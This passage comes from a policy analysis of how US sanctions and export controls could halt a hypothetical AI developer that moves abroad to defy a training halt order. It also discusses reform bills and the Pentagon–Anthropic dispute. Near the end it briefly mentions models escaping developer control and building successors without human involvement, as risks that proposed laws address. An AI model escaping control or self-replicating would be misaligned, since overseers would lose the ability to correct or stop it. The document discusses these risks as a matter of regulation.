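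That is the best case for designation, and it depends on Larkfield continuing to spend at its previous rate. At the lower rate of $150 million a month, which is more likely once the cloud contracts end, the whole run would cost $1.5 billion. The shortfall would be $500 million, about what Manus raised in a single round in October. Investors would be more nervous about a blocked company than they were about Manus, but a government could provide that much.

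The table varies the other assumptions, counting a month as 30 days.

| Assumption | Time to finish | Cost to finish | Shortfall with $3bn | Shortfall with $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, spending unchanged | 300 days | $5bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| Full run, $150m a month | 300 days | $1.5bn | None | $0.5bn |
| As above, but half the chips do other work | 600 days | $3bn | None | $2bn |
| Freeze comes on day 60 of the run, $150m a month | 100 days | $0.5bn | None | None |
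| A run a quarter of the size is enough, $150m a month | 75 days | $0.4bn | None | None |

The timing of the freeze matters more than the amount of money frozen. At $150 million a month, Larkfield's remaining $1 billion would run 30,000 chips for 200 days, or 6 million chip-days. Larkfield could therefore finish with its own money if the freeze came after day 30 of the original run.

Some practical problems would slow Larkfield down. To continue an interrupted run, it needs a recent copy of the half-trained model. If the only copies were on American servers, the freeze would cover them too, and Larkfield would have to restart the run from the beginning. Software written for 100,000 chips might also need changes before it ran well on 30,000.

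A laboratory also needs chips for experiments, not only for its final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. Larkfield could postpone its experiments for one run, but it could not keep postponing them and still build a series of new models. The row in which half the chips do other work may therefore be the most realistic for a company that wants to stay in business.

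The smaller run is the weakest point in the government's case. A halt order might be based on fear of what a model could do, but nobody knows exactly how much computing a given ability requires. If Larkfield's researchers found a method that needed a quarter of the computing, losing 70,000 chips would no longer delay them.

How well designation works also depends on which work officials consider dangerous. If they are worried about a model that Larkfield finished before it left, a freeze comes too late, because the company can run that model on far fewer than 30,000 chips. Designation is much better suited to the danger from years of further research, where no single training run is decisive and slowing Larkfield down reduces the risk.

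Even if Larkfield finishes the project, taking 300 days instead of 90 gives the home state seven more months. How much that delay is worth depends on whether officials use it, for example to negotiate with the host state or to prepare hospitals and power companies for what they fear the model will do.

### One host is enough

The experience of Megaspeed's landlords and of the banks that served sanctioned judges suggests that most companies with American business would drop Larkfield, often before the law required it. But Larkfield needs only one data centre willing to serve it and some way to pay the bill.

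Banks are more likely to comply than technology suppliers. According to a presentation on sanctions at MIT Seminar XXI, private firms under financial pressure reduce their own risks and compliance systems already exist, whereas with technology denial, firms have mixed motives and good-faith compliance is harder to get. The presentation describes other countries' cooperation as a bonus for financial pressure but a necessity for technology denial.

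Larkfield's host already has its chips and would need few American goods during a 300-day run. The threat of an American listing might not deter the host if it had no other foreign business or if the host state owned it. The host state could also pay the data centre directly, so that Larkfield's largest bill would not pass through the banking system.

Larkfield's run would stop the day the company hosting the 30,000 chips switched them off, however much money Larkfield had. If the host kept them on, the freeze could only delay the run. American officials who wanted to stop the project would therefore do better to focus on the host and its government than on finding Larkfield's remaining bank accounts.

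### Replacing 70,000 chips

The same presentation says that targets of sanctions can usually find substitutes, with a partial exception for goods with a monopoly supplier. Advanced AI chips come close to that exception. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of AI computing power and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

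China is the main alternative, and it is short of chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4 percent of that. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

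Chinese chips are also harder to use. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. But it says they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost, and some developers say they already do so on a large scale. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

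This evidence strongly suggests that the world has no substitute for American-controlled computing as a whole, but Larkfield needs to replace only its own small part. Google's quarter of the world total is equivalent to about 5 million H100s, so the total is about 20 million. If Larkfield's chips are H100s, the 70,000 it lost are about a third of one percent of that.

Money need not be an obstacle either. The chips Nvidia is selling in 2026 are each equivalent to almost four H100s on average, so about 18,000 of them, rather than 70,000, could replace what Larkfield lost. At roughly $40,000 each, the price of Nvidia's B300, they would cost perhaps $700 million, plus the cost of housing them. Larkfield had a little over $2.8 billion left.

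Larkfield would still need a willing seller, and if BIS has listed it, the export rules cover those chips worldwide. Smugglers have evaded export rules on a larger scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s reached China illegally through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Those chips went to many buyers over several years, in a country whose government did not mind. A single foreign company that American investigators were already watching would find it harder, though it might still be able to get 18,000 chips.

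Whether the premise about substitutes holds therefore depends on the developer's size. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If a developer of that size lost 70 percent of its computing power, it would have to replace the equivalent of about 830,000 H100s, almost as much as Huawei will make in all of 2026. No supplier outside American control could provide that much. Larkfield, with 100,000 chips, is about as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2023, and it could plausibly find replacements within a year.

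A host state that was hostile to the United States and had its own chips could help much sooner. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a $6.4 billion data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. If its chips achieved their rated performance, Larkfield could complete its 90-day run there in 111 days without using any of its own chips. If they achieved only half that, the run would take 222 days, which is still less than the 300 days it would take on Larkfield's own 30,000 chips.

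China would have to take that computing away from its own developers, who are short of it. It might do so if it wanted Larkfield's researchers and weights badly enough. It could spare the computing more easily if American policy let it buy more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

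### Responses that make matters worse

Customers, investors and a bank account give Larkfield reasons to keep its weights secret and stay on good terms with its neighbours. The more of these ties the cutoff breaks, the less Larkfield has to lose by doing something the home state would object to even more, such as sharing the weights.

**Publishing the weights** would put them beyond the reach of an asset freeze and could win Larkfield admirers. In the 1990s the US government used export controls to restrict strong encryption, but the controls failed once programs such as PGP were freely available around the world (Solicitors Journal, 2026). Unlike those programs, the most advanced AI models usually need a data centre to run, so a published model would at first be useful mainly to governments and large companies, according to the same article. This would give some reassurance to officials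 worried about amateurs, but very little to those worried about other governments.

Officials could discourage Larkfield from publishing by issuing a licence that lets existing customers keep paying it but lapses if it publishes. Larkfield would then have income to lose. But the licence would also weaken the freeze and make the company's money last longer, so officials would have to choose between cutting off its funds and discouraging publication.

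Secondary sanctions almost automatically create a risk that the developer will **move to a rival state**. They work best on hosts in friendly countries, because those hosts have American business to lose. If every French and Singaporean host turned Larkfield away, the remaining offers would come from places where American pressure has little effect. If Larkfield accepted one, the United States would have driven its weights and researchers from an allied country to a competitor.

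Many of Larkfield's staff would probably refuse to move to China. Its 900 US persons would have broken the law by staying with the company, and many of the other 600 presumably chose France or Singapore because they did not want to live in China. The move would also delay Larkfield. But the model weights can be moved without the staff, and a rival state might need only a few dozen people who understood them. Officials could reduce the risk by banning training but leaving ordinary work in the allied country lawful.

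Larkfield might announce that it had stopped and continue in secret through another company. Iran's nuclear weapons programme is a precedent. Iran scaled back the work in 2003 under the threat of American force, according to *When Do Threats Work?*, a study of pressure on countries seeking such weapons. But the programme then went underground and moved into activities that were easier to deny.

Hiding 30,000 chips is difficult. OpenAI's disclosures imply about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, so Larkfield's chips would draw about 33 megawatts. Cooling equipment is also visible from space, and Epoch AI used satellite pictures of it to help work out the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site. A cooperative host state could still disguise the site as ordinary cloud computing. The highest of the smuggling estimates is more than five times the lowest, which suggests that outsiders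 count hidden chips badly.

**Losing contact with safety evaluators** is the least dramatic of the four and probably the most likely, because it would follow from the freeze without any decision by Larkfield. American specialists who test models for dangerous abilities and American security firms that protect Larkfield's weights from theft would be providing services to a blocked company. Larkfield's safety researchers would have to resign if they were US persons. As a result, the home state would know less about the model at the time it had the most reason to worry about it.

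This harm is also the easiest to prevent. OFAC could publish a general licence for safety testing, security work and accident reports, as it did for email and web hosting for the International Criminal Court. Foreign evaluators could rely on the same licence. Larkfield might still refuse to let them in, but the sanctions would not be the reason. Licensing security work would help a company that the government was trying to weaken, but it would also make the model's weights harder to steal, and a thief would be no easier to control than Larkfield.

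The importance of these responses depends on the purpose of the halt order. If officials feared that terrorists would use the model to make a weapon, a published copy would be worse than a secret one, and a freeze that led Larkfield to publish would have defeated its purpose. If they feared that Larkfield would later lose control of a more powerful system, taking away 70 percent of its chips might be worth the risk of an older model leaking.

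### Threatening to designate

A threat of designation would avoid most of these harms if Larkfield gave in to it. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful economic pressure should work at the threat stage, before sanctions are imposed. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them has good reason to concede early. A target that holds out has usually decided that it can withstand them. Studies that count only imposed sanctions therefore include too many targets that resist and leave out the threats that succeeded.

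To test this, Drezner needed disputes with a public record of threats, so he used 195 episodes in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. The target made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of the cases that ended with a threat and in 41.7 percent of those where sanctions followed. The gap was widest for labour standards, where none of the seven imposed sanctions succeeded, and for the environment, where threats succeeded 92 percent of the time and imposed sanctions 53 percent. He called the findings "hardly conclusive".

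Later work supports part of the argument. In *Success of economic sanctions threats*, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) studied a larger set of cases from 1945 to 2005. Threats worked better than imposed sanctions when the two countries had close diplomatic ties, and also when the threatening country was a democracy. They suggest that friendly governments can read each other's intentions, and that elected leaders suffer politically at home for making empty threats. Higher expected costs also made threats more successful, but gave them no systematic advantage over imposed sanctions.

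These results are about governments, so they apply most directly to the host state. A French government that received a private warning from Washington would probably judge correctly how serious it was. Larkfield's founders know American politics, but they might still believe that no President would freeze a famous company founded in California. Hovi and colleagues argue that sanctions can still succeed after they are imposed, but only if the target underestimated the sanctions or the resolve behind them, or wrongly believed that it would suffer them whatever it did, and events then correct the mistake. A founder who lost $5 billion overnight would learn that the threat had been serious.

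Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer comparison, because they too are technical projects that one side values highly and a government on the other side wants to stop. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that American sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but that the credible threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting new ones. By analogy, the threat of designation would have more effect on a developer still deciding whether to leave than on Larkfield, which has already moved.

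A serious drawback of threatening designation is that it would give Larkfield time to empty its New York accounts and copy its weights. Officials could avoid this by announcing in advance that any developer training abroad in defiance of a halt order would immediately lose its American money and cloud contracts. Developers would then know the penalty before they left, but would get no notice of the date.

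### A credible way off the list

Larkfield will comply only if it believes that complying will bring relief from sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", according to *When Do Threats Work?* He saw no way to get the sanctions lifted, so he had no reason to accept the inspectors. The study calls this problem the assurance dilemma. Whatever a government does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. A President who called Larkfield's founders traitors would show resolve, but would also tell them that stopping the run would not save them.

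The study proposes three remedies that could be used against a developer. One is for a government to separate its demands, so that meeting any one of them brings some relief. OFAC might release money for salaries once Larkfield let inspectors confirm that the 30,000 chips were not training anything, and argue separately about whether the company had to come home. Congress did the opposite with South Africa in the 1980s. Its sanctions over apartheid left the country's leaders convinced that giving up nuclear weapons would bring no relief.

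A government can also restrain others who might go on punishing the target. For Larkfield, these would include the Justice Department, which might prosecute its managers for the exports involved in the move, and the committee that controls removals from the Entity List. Congress could interfere too, as it nearly did with Rusal. A promise from OFAC would be worth little unless the other agencies joined it.

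Companies hesitate to confess when a confession may lead to new charges. The remaining remedy is to tell the target what the government already knows. During the talks that ended Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, American and British officials privately shared intelligence with the Libyans to show that admitting the facts would reveal nothing new. Officials could similarly show Larkfield their evidence about its past training runs and agree in writing not to use its admissions against it.

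A government's past behaviour will affect whether anyone believes such promises. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that their credibility depends on the government's power and its reputation for restraint. The American reputation is poor among governments under sanctions. CNAS (2019), a Washington research organisation, wrote that the United States had seriously undermined its assurances over three decades, naming Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. Eight years after the Libyan deal, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow the leader who had agreed to it.

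Its record with companies is better. ZTE and Rusal got relief after they met written terms, and Larkfield's lawyers would know those agreements well. They would probably ask for relief in stages, starting when the chips went idle, because a later President could list the company again and Larkfield could not recover the lost months.

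## Who decides to designate, and by what standard

A later President could list Larkfield again because designation depends heavily on the judgement of a few officials. Critics of American sanctions think this makes the power too dangerous to use on an AI developer. IEEPA does not define an "extraordinary" threat, officials can put a company on the Entity List for a wide range of foreign policy reasons, and judges seldom overrule decisions made under either power. Officials could use these powers against a company that had only displeased the President, as well as one that was training a dangerous model.

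Defenders of the power reply that only the executive can act fast enough. Larkfield could empty its New York accounts in an afternoon, while Congress would probably need months to pass a law. By then Larkfield might have finished its training run.

But officials who hurry make mistakes. *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers* (Boyle 2021), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, says that in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officials wanted a major round of terrorism designations every four weeks. Treasury officials later acknowledged that some of the early evidence was quite weak. OFAC listed Garad Jama, a naturalised American, who then could not get a job and heard nothing from OFAC until he sued. It removed him after nine months for lack of evidence. The need for speed can justify freezing an account overnight, but not ignoring the owner for months afterwards.

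### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how officials might misuse a broad security power against an AI company. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, formally found that the company posed a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

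The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the use of each in a separate court. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that law, ruling that the law did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

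The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. Judge Katsas, who had also written the decision restoring most of the sanctions on Francesca Albanese, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

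Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Such a company might also count as a supply chain risk because it could deny the government access.

The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The California judge saw retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, since it had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. Court review therefore may not protect against officials who hide a bad motive behind a more acceptable one.

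On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

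The designation was much milder than sanctions. It froze no property and applied only to Pentagon work, and investors reportedly later valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. But officials had used a law about sabotage against a company that wanted stricter limits on its own product. If a developer left the United States after a dispute like this, as several Europeans urged Anthropic to do, it would become a foreign company and so be easier to sanction. The government that had objected to its safety limits would then decide whether it was a threat.

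### Companies that officials chose not to list

Officials have also held back from using their powers for reasons unrelated to the danger a company posed. In 2025 the committee that decides Entity List designations approved listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department did not publish the listings, Reuters reported in June 2026 (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, The Straits Times, 2026). A senior State Department official had said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced chips illegally through shell companies in South-East Asia.

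Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with China. BIS did not explain the delay. The pause itself was publicly visible, since BIS added no one to the list between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. On that date it listed Megaspeed and six other companies, but not DeepSeek.

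This restraint may have been sensible, because the United States needed the rare earth minerals that China had agreed to keep selling. But it means the committee's vote does not settle whether a company is listed. Officials could also hold off on designating Larkfield if the host state had something Washington wanted. They would probably worry most about a developer that moved to China, but they might also be most reluctant to list it.

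The threat against Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has not led to a listing either. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model and of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, a method called distillation, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had built a system that made large-scale copying hard to detect.

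On 22 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (quoted in Güldoğan, 2026). BIS also began investigating how Chinese companies were getting restricted chips. Moonshot was not among the seven companies BIS listed in November, and the Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned it. The threat may still have had some effect, because Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a reported valuation of about $50 billion and had a lot to lose.

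When several departments share a power, each can blame another for not using it. Bessent told CNBC that Commerce "had the pen" on Megaspeed, and the President then backed the Commerce Secretary, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have forced officials to decide on a listing within 30 days.

### What Congress can do about an emergency

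Congress meant to supervise emergency sanctions closely. When it passed IEEPA in 1977, a House committee wrote that emergencies should be "rare and brief". The President must publish each declaration and report to Congress every six months, and an emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. But Presidents routinely renew emergencies, and the one over Iran has lasted since 1979.

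Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the President's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way, so Congress replaced the procedure with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

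The Congress that meets in January 2027 would face the same obstacle. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they could pass a resolution to end an emergency over AI. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so the Democrats could need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

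Congress also could not use a termination vote to correct a mistaken designation of Larkfield alone, because the vote would end the whole emergency and unblock every other company that OFAC had blocked under it. Congress has even fewer such checks on the Entity List, because the Export Control Reform Act is permanent and BIS does not need an emergency to list a company.

A blocked company can petition OFAC to remove it from the list. It may argue that OFAC had too little evidence, or offer to change its structure or replace its managers. But OFAC, which made the original decision, also decides the petition. According to Boyle, OFAC has no deadline or required standard for judging petitions and does not have to grant a meeting. In 2019 the government added 372 organisations to its sanctions lists and removed 62.

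OFAC has similar freedom over licences, which would determine whether Larkfield's customers stayed online. The *New York Times* obtained records of OFAC's licences in 2010 and found signs of political pressure. In one case, officials were preparing to refuse a Hawaiian company a licence until a senator intervened. Shortly before the intervention, the applicant had made a first donation of $2,000 to the senator.

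### Proposals to reform IEEPA

Boyle's main proposal is to make sanctions lapse, rather than continue, if Congress does nothing. The President could still impose them immediately, but they would end after 90 days unless both houses approved them. No senator could filibuster the vote. Congress would then vote every year on all existing programmes together, and a majority could remove any one of them.

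This would answer much of the argument about speed. Larkfield's planned training run takes 90 days, so a freeze on the first day would cover the whole run before Congress had to vote. But Larkfield would have an incentive to hold out and lobby for the vote to fail, because OFAC would then have to release Larkfield's $5 billion.

Boyle would also require the threat to have its source in "whole or primary part" outside the United States, rather than in "whole or substantial part" as the law now requires. That would be harder to prove against Larkfield, which rents 70 percent of its chips from American cloud providers. A government lawyer would have to argue that the decisions made in the host state mattered more than the location of the chips.

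Another proposal might protect Larkfield even after it moved. Boyle suggests that Congress consider allowing sanctions on US persons only after a criminal conviction for the activities behind the sanctions. The rule would also cover companies that US persons control and own at least half of. If Larkfield's shareholders were still mostly American, its foreign parent could qualify, and the government would have to win a conviction before designating it. Officials could hold its assets during the prosecution. Boyle was thinking of Americans who cannot buy food without a licence, and there is less reason to give the same protection to a company with $8 billion.

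Peter Harrell, a former official in the Obama administration, proposed a narrower check that would require Congress to approve any action with an economic impact above $1 billion or $2 billion. Freezing Larkfield's deposits would probably need a vote under this rule, while most designations of individuals would not. Congress has shown little enthusiasm for such votes. When a Senate committee approved a bill to limit emergency powers during President Trump's first term, it exempted almost all IEEPA sanctions to preserve the President's flexibility.

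### Bills before Congress

The administration prefers to let AI companies police themselves. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with the President that relied mostly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's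 MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Any of these bills could help the government act against a developer that has moved abroad by giving the original halt order a firmer legal basis. A rule about releasing models would also be easier to enforce from the United States than a rule about training them. Larkfield would still want American customers, and officials could refuse to let it sell them an unapproved model, but they could not put an evaluator in a data centre abroad without the host state's consent.

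H.R. 8283, a House bill, would link the copying of American AI models to sanctions and the Entity List. The bill fits the accusations against Moonshot better than a case like Larkfield's, because a company that takes its own models abroad is not copying anyone else's by doing so.

Supporters of tighter chip controls also want to add several measures to the annual defence bill. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Senate proposals would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and would ask the Commerce Department to track chips. Tracking might help officials find a dealer secretly supplying Larkfield. The licence review would give Congress a say when the President relaxes a restriction, whereas Boyle wants Congress to have a say when the President imposes one.

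Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members arrive, but that the scope and timing of any AI safety law are uncertain under divided government.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed principles for such a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his plan would let regulators block the training or release of models that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. It would also include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from building its own successor without human involvement.

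The plan would change what a developer gains by leaving. If Larkfield stayed and obeyed the waiting period, it would lose at most 90 days on each model. If it left and lost its rented chips, its 90-day training run would take 300 days, a delay of 210 days. Larkfield would therefore have little reason to leave over a short, predictable wait, but much more reason if it were ordered to stop indefinitely.

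Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill with a narrower power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and that the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold, since the law would apply to its own models. Baker Botts mentions no provision for developers that move abroad.

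### What a designation rule would need

A rule for departed developers would need to depend on what they do rather than where they are based. The data-centre rule of November 2026 depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is easy to check but does not distinguish a reckless developer in France from a careful one. A better rule would apply when a developer had continued work forbidden by a lawful halt order and that work carried the kind of risk the order was meant to prevent.

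The thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill could define that risk, although nobody can reliably predict what a half-trained model will be able to do. The amount of computing is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The rule would also need to apply to foreign companies doing similar work, or it would just punish emigration. It could exempt a developer whose host state enforced comparable limits.

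The drafters would have to choose their words carefully, because Anthropic won under a law that referred to "an adversary" and lost under one that referred to "any person". They could state that refusing government business is not a ground for designation.

OFAC now needs only a "reasonable basis" for finding that a target meets the criteria. That is probably enough for the first freeze, because the money might be gone before officials could prove more. Keeping the freeze in place would require stronger evidence. Boyle proposes giving designated Americans the record of the decision within a week. A departed developer could receive the same, with a summary of anything secret, and a judge could then review the evidence within about a month.

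Officials would find it hardest to prove what the developer had done since it left. They could use chip sales and a data centre's power consumption to estimate how much computing power it had, but not to determine what it was training. The developer could respond by letting in independent evaluators, and the judge could take a refusal into account.

A designation could reasonably last 90 days at first, but the rule would have to allow renewals. Larkfield has enough money abroad to easily wait out a freeze that was certain to end after 90 days. Each renewal would need new evidence that the danger still existed, because AI improves quickly. A model that alarms officials one year may be no more capable than freely available models the next, which would leave little reason to keep punishing its developer.

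The designation would need to state what the company must do to be delisted, such as leaving its chips idle and letting inspectors confirm this. OFAC would also need a deadline for answering delisting petitions, which could be the 60 days Boyle proposes for licence applications. Meeting the conditions would also have to end any Entity List designation, which would require changing the rule that lets a single department keep a company on that list.

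Congress could also adapt Ricketts's idea and give reluctant officials 30 days either to designate a developer that met the criteria or to tell Congress in writing why they had not. A President could still decide that a trade deal was more important, but would have to tell Congress so.
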